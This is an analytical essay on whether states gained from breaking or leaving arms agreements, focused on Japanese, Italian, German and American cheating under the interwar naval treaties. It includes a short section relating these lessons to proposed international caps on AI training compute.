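# Who gained when past arms limitation agreements broke down

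## What it means to gain when an arms agreement ends

In an arms limitation agreement, rival states each agree to limit or give up some kind of weapon on the understanding that the others will do the same. Over the past century, states have made such agreements on battleships, nuclear tests, missile defences and biological weapons. Some of these agreements still hold. Others ended when a party withdrew, and a few parties secretly broke the rules while the agreement was in force. A government considering such an agreement has to ask whether, if the limit fails, a state that kept it will be worse off than one that did not.

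In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that this fear that a rival will build in secret and profit from the lead is an obvious but incomplete explanation of why states rarely limit arms. A state can let its rival inspect, and a rival that detects cheating early can respond before the cheater gains much.

A state caught violating an arms agreement does not necessarily lose by it. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point before most of the Cold War treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes the responses Iklé had in mind. The injured state can take "restorative" measures,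 which return the military balance to where it was. These are a weak deterrent, because a violator who faces nothing worse may gain if undetected and come out about even if caught. The injured state can also abandon negotiated restraint and arm beyond the old balance, leaving the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé doubted that governments would make the sacrifice this requires.

### Violation, withdrawal and resumption

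People use the word "cheating" for three kinds of conduct that differ in law and in how much warning they give.

A secret violation is a breach by a state that still claims to keep the agreement. Such a state is a violator, and a state that stays within the limit until the agreement ends is a compliant state. Secret violations are dangerous because the violator's rivals get no warning, but secrecy also limits the violator, because a weapon that must stay hidden is hard to build in quantity and hard to train with. Some violations also matter more than others. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, sorts them into technical or unintended lapses, breaches of little substance that become politically important, and breaches of real military significance, which could alter a strategic or regional balance. A radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk plainly broke the 1972 treaty on missile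 defences, but it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

Open withdrawal is lawful if the state follows the treaty's procedure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice. The Biological Weapons Convention requires only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have endangered the state's supreme interests. The length of notice matters because both the withdrawing state and its rivals can use the time to prepare, though the withdrawing state may have started earlier.

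A state can also gain by suddenly resuming an activity it had voluntarily halted. A moratorium is a declared pause that no treaty makes binding, so a state that ends one has no notice period to observe and breaks no treaty, though it may well break its word. It can also lawfully prepare beforehand. Even a treaty may permit such preparation. Ifft points out that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, and that clear evidence of preparations would not entitle other parties to demand an inspection. One side can therefore gain a head start, meaning a capability or preparation that its rival lacks on the day a limit fails, without committing a violation.

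The three main historical cases cover all of this conduct, and Japan fits two categories because it broke the naval limits in secret and later withdrew with proper notice. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that every party to the naval agreements between the wars pursued advantage within the limits, while Germany and Japan also cheated. The Soviet Union suddenly resumed nuclear testing in 1961, which broke a moratorium but violated no treaty. Its biological weapons programme secretly violated a treaty that is still in force.

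Five powers signed the Washington treaty in February 1922, and the London treaty of 1930 extended its limits to smaller warships. Japan gave notice at the end of December 1934, and Time magazine reported that both treaties would lapse on 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated over a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and in 1963 the three governments agreed to ban all tests except those underground. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, that convention opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975 and now has 189 parties. The Soviet Union helped write it but ran a large secret programme in breach of it. A defector described the work to British intelligence in 1989, and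 Russia's president admitted it in 1992.

How long a violator can keep its secret depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgement on whether the data amount to compliance. Everyday usage covers both, and this wider sense suits cases as different as shipyards and germ laboratories. Verification also creates a security risk, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman consider this risk the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that the naval treaties avoided it because ordinary espionage was enough to keep track of something as large as a battleship.

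### Three measures and two baselines

A state can "gain" from the end of an agreement in several senses, and much of the disagreement about the historical record comes from mixing them up. Three measures help separate them.

The most direct measure of gain is each side's capability on the day the limit failed. This includes ships in service, tested warhead designs or working production lines, along with preparations such as a test site ready for use. It shows whether one side had a head start. The measure is hard to apply to the Soviet biological programme because the Biological Weapons Convention never lapsed, so there is no such day. The nearest substitute is the period from 1989 to 1992, when the secret programme became known.

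Capability two to five years later shows whether the head start lasted. Once the limit has gone, both sides can build, and the outcome depends heavily on reserve capacity, meaning the industry, money and skilled people that a state can turn to the technology. The crossing time is how long the side that started behind takes to draw level. The two-to-five-year window is a judgement, based on the fact that even a rival that reacts at once has little to show much earlier, while other events, above all wars, outweigh the effect of the agreement much later.

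The political or military result is what the extra capability gained the state, if anything, such as territory, a concession or a victory. The result can also be negative, because rivals who discover the extra capability may rearm or form an alliance, leaving the state with more weapons than before but less security.

Each measure also needs a baseline. The baseline can be the rival's position, which shows who was ahead and by how much, or what each side would have had without an agreement. The two can give opposite answers, because a state may trail its rival but still be closer to it than it would have been without the agreement.

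The debate over the test ban of 1963 depended on this difference. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts that the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at the underground testing that remained legal. The United States was already ahead, and McNamara claimed that it would be further ahead with the treaty than without it. It is harder to say who gained from the naval treaty of 1922, because both the American and Japanese governments could believe that they had done well. The treaty allowed the United States ten tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for every six of Japan's. But the United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, and Maurer judges that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia.

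Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement, so any figure for it is an estimate. Sometimes there is good evidence for one. The Washington treaty, which the State Department printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), obliged the parties to abandon their building programmes for capital ships and to dispose of many ships already built or under construction. Those plans give some idea of the fleets that an open race would have produced. Secret laboratory programmes leave no comparable record. Comparing the position after an agreement with the position before it is a different exercise, because the rivals' forces would have changed in the meantime even without the agreement. Iklé allowed for this when he wrote of restoring the situation "that would have existed without an agreement".

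Coe and Vaynman build the no-agreement baseline into a formal model. A state that has promised not to arm can invest in arms secretly at a cost *k*, and in any one period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what a newly armed state can expect from a war or an arms race, and *V* is what it can expect if the deal collapses and both sides act as they would without one. The prize is the difference between them, which δ discounts because it arrives a period later. On the left, *S* is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, out of what the two sides save by not racing or fighting. The bracket is the chance of forfeiting that reward because the attempt comes to light, either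 by succeeding or by being detected. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and spies catch 30 per cent of the failures, the chance is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37 per cent. The deal becomes easier to hold as monitoring improves and harder as the prize grows. *W* covers everything that happens after the violator has armed, including a race in which the rival overtakes it. The historical cases bear on how large *W* has been in practice, which the model does not estimate.

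An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that states A and B each own 100 missiles and agree to build no more. B has the larger industry, and without an agreement it would build 60 missiles a year while A would build 20. The agreement lasts five years, during which A secretly builds 20 missiles. Then it collapses, and both sides build as fast as they can.

| | A's missiles | B's missiles | A's lead |
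|---|---|---|---|
| Day the limit fails | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| Three years later | 180 | 280 | −100 |
| Same day, had there been no agreement | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| Three years later, had there been no agreement | 260 | 580 | −320 |

On the day the limit fails, A is ahead of B, and the cheating appears to have worked. B catches up within six months, and after three years A is 100 missiles behind. A has still done well compared with having no agreement, which would have left it 320 behind. Cheating explains little of this gain, since it brought A only 20 missiles. Most of the gain came from the limit itself, which held back B's larger industry for five years. If A's secret arsenal now frightens B's neighbours into signing a defence pact with B, A may lose politically whatever the missile count.

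### Compute caps and the question about AI

Governments and researchers now face the same question about artificial intelligence, where the most often proposed limit is on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Compute is commonly measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. More training compute has generally produced more capable systems, and *Trends in AI*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compute appeals to negotiators because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make.

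A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute used in AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is low; the paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute.

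Unlike a ton of battleship, a unit of compute yields more each year. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI capability a given amount of compute produces, rises as methods and training data improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that it improves two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50, and warns that the underlying data are poor. Even at threefold, a system that needs nine units of compute today would need one unit in two years. Capability can therefore keep rising under a cap fixed in FLOP, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well. Verification also becomes harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities is the first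 part of enforcement to become unworkable.

Opponents of a treaty limiting AI argue partly from history. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign limits and ignore them while American law makes American companies comply fully. They compare this with German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties, and conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny its rivals the hardware. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, an earlier study from their institute, the National Institute for Public Policy, examined why states broke agreements in four cases and how others responded. Good evidence shows that Germany and the Soviet Union broke their commitments, but this does not establish that they gained by doing so. Dodge and Hochberg do not compare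 what each side held when the limits failed or a few years afterwards.

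## Cheating under the Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

Historians can compare the ships each country was allowed with the ships it built more easily for the naval treaties than for most arms agreements, because the treaties set each party a limit in tons for each main type of warship. Japan, Italy and Germany all built ships heavier than they declared. For much of the period, the United States had a smaller fleet than the treaties allowed.

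### The limits of 1922 and 1930

The Washington treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and apart from a few named exceptions, no country could start building a new one for ten years. A separate limit for aircraft carriers allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000, with a normal maximum of 27,000 tons per ship. Other fighting ships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty did not limit their number, and navies were soon designing cruisers to the 10,000-ton limit.

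All these figures refer to standard displacement. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States defines this as the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare water for the boilers). The ton is 2,240 pounds, slightly more than a metric ton. Many accounts instead give a weight that includes some or all of the fuel, and a large cruiser could carry 2,000 tons of oil. Comparing that weight with the treaty limit overstates the violation.

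The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed, in Article XIX, to leave their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific as they were. The United States could not develop bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa and several other island groups. Hawaii, Singapore and the main Japanese islands were exempt.

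The London treaty of 1930 extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 and closed the gap on smaller ships. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives these ceilings, in tons, for the three powers that accepted them:

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with 8-inch guns | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
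| Cruisers with guns up to 6.1 inches | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

France and Italy refused this part of the treaty, so only the Washington limits bound them.

### Why Japan wanted 70 per cent

Both navies expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight a decisive battle in the western Pacific, and each had a rule of thumb for the strength it would need. Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* sets out the two calculations. Some Japanese strategists assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 10/7 the size of the Japanese, or 43 per cent larger, which was not quite enough. At 60 per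 cent, the American fleet would be 67 per cent larger and could expect to win.

American planners assumed that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from its main base, because of poor maintenance, fouled hulls, falling morale and attacks on the way. It would lose 30 per cent by the time it fought in the western Pacific, so an American fleet with a strength of 10 would fight as 7. That would make it equal to a Japanese fleet of 7 and about 17 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 6. Even that advantage looked small, and war games in which the fleet sailed straight for the Philippines generally showed that it could meet disaster. From 1934 the navy planned a slower advance from one island base to the next.

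Neither side could feel safe at the ratio the other wanted. Japan accepted a 60 per cent ratio in capital ships at Washington, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, its chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, demanded the freeze on Pacific bases to make up for it. Without a developed base in the Philippines or Guam, an American fleet would have to fight a very long way from Hawaii.

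Many Japanese officers still regarded the ratio as a defeat. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition to arms limitation, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff. According to Zimm, to offset its smaller numbers the navy trained intensively, planned to wear down the American fleet with submarines and light forces before the main battle, and tried to make each new ship better, ton for ton, than its American equivalent. The last aim produced most of the violations.

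### Declared and actual tonnage

Japan's four Myoko-class cruisers, called the *Nachi* class in some sources, are the best-documented example. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare describes how they outgrew the treaty limit of 10,000 tons standard. The original design came to exactly that figure, equivalent to 11,850 metric tons on trials with part of the fuel aboard. The Naval General Staff then put back the torpedo tubes, which the designer had left out because he thought them as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. It also added two secondary guns and, later, a deckhouse for extra accommodation. The staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons, so it knew that the ships would break the treaty.

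*Nachi* displaced 13,338 metric tons on trials, almost 1,500 more than the original design. Only about a third of the excess was therefore planned, and the rest came from a failure to control weight during design and construction. The same history puts the ship's standard displacement at about 11,250 tons, 12 per cent over the limit, though Japan reported the class as compliant. Zimm gives an excess of at least 1,000 tons and "more likely 3,000". The higher figure fits the trial weight of about 13,100 treaty tons, but that weight includes fuel, which the treaty excluded from standard displacement. Each ship's standard displacement was probably between 1,000 and 1,300 tons over the limit.

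The four Takao-class cruisers followed. Japan declared them at 9,850 tons, and modern reference works usually put them at a little over 11,000.

These ships used up Japan's allowance for cruisers with 8-inch guns. According to Navypedia, an online warship reference, the London treaty still let Japan build about 51,000 tons of cruisers with smaller guns by the end of 1936. The naval staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons, the Mogami class, and two of 8,450, which became the Tone class. Japanese designers could not fit fifteen 6.1-inch guns and the usual speed and armour into 8,500 tons, and the Mogamis came out far heavier. It is harder to say how much heavier. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), a US Navy recognition sheet, lists 8,500 tons as the official figure and 14,000 as an estimate, but it does not specify how much fuel the estimate includes. It also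 describes the ships after Japan had replaced their original guns with ten 8-inch guns each.

Japan designed the Mogamis to take the larger guns but fitted them secretly in the late 1930s, after the treaties had expired, so the change was not itself a violation. Preparing for it in the design was lawful and gave Japan a head start. With the two Tones, which also received 8-inch guns, Japan could go from twelve heavy cruisers to eighteen, as many as the London treaty had allowed the United States.

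The gap between declared and actual weight was largest for the carriers *Soryu* and *Hiryu*. Zimm writes that Japan listed them at 10,500 tons each when they exceeded 18,000, though the higher figure again appears to include fuel. The usual figures for standard displacement are about 16,000 tons for *Soryu* and 17,000 for *Hiryu*. Both were well under the 27,000-ton limit for a single carrier, but the false figures mattered because total carrier tonnage was also limited. Japan had already used most of its 81,000 tons on older carriers, and the declared weights took up much less of the remainder than the true ones would have.

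Zimm suggests that ships so far over the limit probably made it necessary for Japan to leave the treaties. This explanation fits the Myoko class better than the carriers, because Japan gave notice that it would leave in December 1934, a month after it began building *Soryu* and well over a year before it began *Hiryu*. Neither carrier was in service when the limits lapsed.

Three other cases belong beside the Japanese ones.

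| Ship or class | Limit or declared figure (tons) | Approximate standard displacement (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko class (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,250 | 12% |
| Takao class (Japan) | 9,850 | 11,350 | 15% |
| *Soryu* (Japan) | 10,500 | 16,000 | 52% |
| *Hiryu* (Japan) | 10,500 | 17,000 | 62% |
| Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,500 or more | at least 15% |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
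| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

Italy's four Zara-class cruisers had much thicker armour than most ships of their type, which put them over the treaty limit of 10,000 tons.

The United States relied on a generous reading of the Washington treaty to exceed the limit on converted carriers. Each party could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, came out at about 36,000 tons. The United States justified the difference by another clause, which let the parties add up to 3,000 tons to a ship as protection against air and submarine attack. That clause concerns the reconstruction of "retained" ships, whereas *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were unfinished hulls when the United States began converting them.

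Uncertainty about what the treaty allowed could also hold a state back. The treaty restricted the rebuilding of old battleships. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes this rule as contrary to normal practice, since navies had always updated their major warships. In 1922 the US Navy asked Congress for money to alter its battleships' turrets so the guns could elevate further and outrange the British. Congress refused at first, partly because it doubted that the treaty allowed the change. Captain Joseph Reeves of the Naval War College then calculated that at ranges of 24,000 to 30,000 yards the British fleet had three to six times the fighting strength of the American fleet, despite equal tonnage limits. Congress approved the first funds in March 1926, more than three years after the request.

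Germany came under the limits through the Anglo-German agreement of June 1935, which capped its fleet at 35 per cent of Britain's. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes that Germany also accepted the Washington and London treaties' rules on individual ships. Germany began *Bismarck* in 1936 and declared it at 35,000 tons, but the ship was nearly 7,000 tons heavier. By the time it entered service in 1940, Germany had renounced the agreement and was at war with Britain.

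### What the extra tonnage bought

Part of the Myoko class's extra weight was torpedo armament. In the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, two ships of the class, *Nachi* and *Haguro*, sank two Dutch cruisers and a destroyer with torpedoes, though their long-range gunnery was poor. This is the best evidence that the cheating helped Japan in combat, but it is weak. The treaties had lapsed more than five years earlier, and Japan had rebuilt the ships since then. It could lawfully have installed the same tubes in 1937. Cheating gave Japan better ships during the treaty years, when it fought none of the other parties, and spared it some work afterwards.

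Japan's gain across the whole fleet was modest. If the eight Myoko and Takao cruisers exceeded their limits by about 11,000 tons in all, Japan's real tonnage of heavy cruisers rose from 60 to about 66 per cent of the American ceiling. This was a useful step towards 70 per cent, but only in one category. To reach 70 per cent in capital ships, Japan would have needed another 52,500 tons, which was more than a battleship's worth and too much for any navy to hide.

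The excess weight also harmed the ships. *Nachi* floated almost four feet deeper than her designers intended, which left only six feet of her armour belt above the water amidships and one foot at the bow and stern. In speed trials, only two of the class's four ships beat their designed speed of 35.5 knots, even though the navy ran them unusually light.

Smaller ships suffered worse, because Japanese designers had put heavy weapons on light hulls. The torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in 1934. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon during manoeuvres about 250 miles off north-eastern Japan. According to *The 4th Fleet incident*, a Japanese engineering case study in the Failure Knowledge Database, the waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged many other vessels. Ships of this class had served for seven years without trouble, but investigators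 concluded that the hulls were too weak. The authorities kept the facts secret, according to the study, and the navy later reinforced the ships.

Not all of these failures resulted from breaking the treaties. A ship can be within its tonnage limit and still carry too many guns for its hull, and the destroyers' main fault was a lack of structural strength. But the navy's policy of seeking more from each ton than its designers could safely deliver led to both the weak hulls and the overweight cruisers. Repairs then took up shipyard time and added more weight.

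### Naval attachés and what they missed

Neither treaty provided for inspection. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the agreements made between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection body. Each state reported its own ships. It had to give the others the standard displacement, length, beam and draft of each new capital ship or carrier when it laid the keel and again on completion, and the London treaty extended this duty to most smaller warships. Governments relied on naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies, and on other intelligence to check these reports. The attachés rarely complained that they lacked information.

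Coe and Vaynman claim that espionage sufficed to monitor the naval treaties. This holds for the number of battleships, and largely for the size of their guns, but weight is much harder to see. An observer on the quay can count turrets and estimate length, yet a cruiser 1,200 tons overweight looks almost the same as a legal one. The overweight ship does sit lower in the water, so an inspector with access to the hull could have caught the Myoko class by measuring its draft.

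The errors lasted for years. According to a second unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, British naval intelligence gave Winston Churchill the right number of Japanese carriers, eight, in August 1941, but understated the displacement of *Soryu*, *Hiryu* and the smaller *Ryujo* by about 40 per cent. It also credited the eight with 362 aircraft when they carried 473, wrongly listed the Mogami and Tone classes with 6-inch guns, and included a 14,000-ton cruiser with 12-inch guns that did not exist. The British and Americans learned of the Mogamis' new armament only from photographs taken at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The American recognition sheets made after the battle corrected the Mogami class, but the sheet for the *Nachi Class* still gave 10,000 tons, and the one for the *Atago Class* (1942), another name for the Takaos, repeated Japan's figure of 9,850.

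American officers suspected that Japan was fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, contrary to Article XIX. Japan let no foreign naval observers tour the islands, so nobody could settle the matter at the time. Researchers for the agency's study later examined Japanese records and could not substantiate the charge. By then the suspicion had helped to convince Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

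The study concluded that the Washington and London treaties and the Anglo-German agreement "appear to have been honored by their signatories". It also found that the evidence did not support the charge, made at the Nuremberg trials, that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed displacement. The figures for *Bismarck*, the Japanese cruisers and the carriers show that the study was wrong about compliance. The Americans already had some of the evidence, since their navy had doubted the official tonnage of the Mogami class in a 1942 sheet on those ships.

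The error weakens the study's general finding that states break the terms others impose on them and keep the ones they negotiate. The researchers inferred this from the many violations they found of the Versailles treaty, which had inspectors, and the scarcity of violations of the naval treaties, which had none. They may be partly right, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden, and the naval treaties appeared to have few violations partly because nobody weighed the ships. The overweight ships do not contradict the study's judgment that there was no sudden upset of the balance of power, even under the treaties with the most violations.

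Naval Gazing, a history blog, makes a related case for the naval limits, arguing that a state could pass off a 12,000-ton cruiser as a 10,000-ton one, but not a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. Even weak monitoring kept most cheating within 10 to 20 per cent of the declared figure. The two carriers far exceeded that range, though each was still well below the treaty's weight limit for a single carrier.

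### American building below the limits

While Japan was building slightly more than the treaties allowed, Zimm notes that the United States had not reached its limits in cruisers and destroyers. He adds that by 1936 the ratio of American to Japanese total tonnage was close to 10:7, which Japanese planners had wanted in 1922.

The treaties account for only part of that figure. If both navies had built up to every treaty limit, from capital ships to submarines, Japan would have had about 64 per cent of American tonnage. The London treaty raised Japan's share by allowing it 70 per cent of American tonnage in destroyers and lighter cruisers, and equality in submarines. It also required the United States to delay the last three of its eighteen heavy cruisers, so until 1936 Japan's allowance in that class was about 72 per cent of the 150,000 tons the Americans could complete.

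Cheating explains little of the remaining difference between 64 and 70 per cent. The 11,000 tons of excess in the Myoko and Takao classes raise Japan's share by less than one percentage point. Doubling that excess to cover the Mogamis and smaller ships still raises it by less than two points. For Japan to reach 70 per cent while keeping to its own ceilings, the United States would have had to be nearly 100,000 tons short of its limits. These estimates are rough, because Zimm's ratio is approximate and Japan may not have filled every category, but the American shortfall clearly mattered several times more than Japanese cheating.

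It is less certain that the treaties caused that restraint. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study concluded that the failure to build up to treaty strength was probably the only factor that significantly affected the naval balance in the Far East before the mid-1930s. It did not blame the treaties, and argued that because Americans were so reluctant to build, Japan's advantage might have been much greater without limits on Japanese construction. Naval Gazing goes further and suggests that the limits helped the American and British navies during the Depression, because admirals could present them to their governments as a target to build up to.

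The study also contains evidence for the opposite view. The American public had become so attached to naval reduction that leaders could ignore the shortfall, and rearmament remained politically difficult even when no new treaty was possible. In the talks of 1935 and 1936, the American government therefore could not credibly threaten to outbuild Japan if Japan abandoned the limits. The United States had the money and the shipyards to do so, but the Japanese delegates had seen it leave much of its allowance unused for more than a decade.

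## The naval building race after Japan left the treaties

Japan left the naval treaties while they were working in its favour. The United States had built less than the treaties allowed, which let the Japanese fleet reach about 70 per cent of American tonnage. Five years after the limits lapsed, the ratio for ships in service was roughly the same, but the United States was building four times as many surface warships as Japan.

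### Notice and walkout

On 29 December 1934 the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, gave notice that Japan would end the 1922 treaty. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito added that Japan had no intention of proceeding to "naval aggrandisement". Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, regretted the decision in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

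Japan's notice of withdrawal took effect on 31 December 1936, the day the London treaty of 1930 also expired. The London treaty had required a conference in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. When the conference met that December, the Japanese delegates demanded a "common upper limit", meaning one ceiling for all the largest navies. They said they hoped for a ceiling so low that Japan itself would have to make substantial cuts, and they offered small adjustments for countries with special needs.

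Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, rejected Japan's proposal for equal fleets at the session of 15 January 1936. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that equal fleets would not give equal security, because a country's defence also depends on its distance from other powers, its fortifications and its outlying possessions. A Japanese navy as large as the American one would be far stronger than Japan needed to defend its own waters. The larger navies would also have had to scrap many ships to come down to the common level. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), he told the Senate that Japan was asking to replace a ratio of 5-5-3 with either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5.

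Japan walked out the same day. The *Los Angeles Times* greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!" According to the U.S. Naval Institute, few in Washington or London were alarmed, because American and British leaders were confident of winning any race that followed.

### What Japan prepared before the limits ended

Japan prepared early for the end of the limits. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, notes that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, immediately after the restrictions ended. Japan could plan for that date in 1931, three years before it gave notice, because the London treaty had a fixed expiry date.

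Japan's most ambitious preparation was the Yamato class, the largest battleships any navy has built. According to Zimm, the Japanese navy began designing battleships far above the treaty limits as soon as Japan announced its withdrawal. By some accounts, the naval staff had asked for studies two months earlier. The navy chose a design in March 1937, after more than twenty versions. It displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, where the treaties had allowed at most 16-inch guns.

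Japan based the size of its *Yamato*-class battleships on the width of the Panama Canal. The United States wanted battleships that could pass through the canal's 110-foot-wide locks, and Japanese planners calculated that a ship that narrow could not carry guns as large as *Yamato*'s. Japan could not build as many battleships as the United States, but it hoped each of its own would outrange and outlast any American opponent.

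The navy hid the work by screening the hulls at the shipyards, using huge curtains of sisal rope at Nagasaki, and by describing the guns in official papers as 40-centimetre (about 16-inch) weapons. The deception worked. Zimm notes that in 1942 Allied intelligence still put *Yamato* at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

None of this violated the treaties, because they did not forbid designing oversized ships and Japan did not begin building *Yamato* until November 1937. The head start from two years of secret design gave Japan a much larger battleship than its rivals had, but not an earlier one. The United States began its first new battleship, *North Carolina*, a week before *Yamato* and completed it eight months sooner. Britain began *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the first day it lawfully could.

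Japan gained more in practice from two aircraft carriers, *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*, which would have put it over its total carrier allowance under the treaties. It began building them after the treaties lapsed and completed both by September 1941, just in time for them to join the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### The escalator clause

After Japan walked out, the United States, Britain and France negotiated a weaker treaty, which they signed on 25 March 1936. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits the size of individual ships but not the total size of any fleet. The maximum is 35,000 tons for battleships, 23,000 for carriers and 2,000 for submarines. Each party must also give the others details of a new ship at least four months before starting it. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942.

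The three powers had to decide how to protect themselves against a rival that had not signed. They included three provisions:

- Article 4 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937.
- Article 25, usually called the escalator clause, applied if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits. A party that felt threatened could notify the others of what it proposed to do and why. They would then consult, to keep the departure as small as possible, and after three months the party could go ahead.
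- Article 26 let a party change its annual building programme, within the limits, after any other change that materially affected its security.

Article 4 was the first to take effect. In January 1937, Japan told Britain that it opposed limiting the size of guns without limiting the number of ships (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). It never accepted the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States could still change its plans and gave *North Carolina* 16-inch guns, although the ship's armour was still designed to resist 14-inch shells. Britain had urged the other powers to accept the 14-inch gun and had already ordered guns of that size. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, Britain had approved a plan for ten new battleships in January 1936 and needed the first of them quickly. Its five King George V-class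 ships therefore went to war with 14-inch guns, a disadvantage that resulted from Britain committing itself to the limit before it knew whether Japan would accept it.

Article 25 was harder to use, because it required showing that Japan was building an oversized ship. In early 1938, as Time reported, the three governments heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had declined on 12 February to give the information (Hansard, 1938). According to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, Japan explained that a country with an inferior navy had to keep its plans secret.

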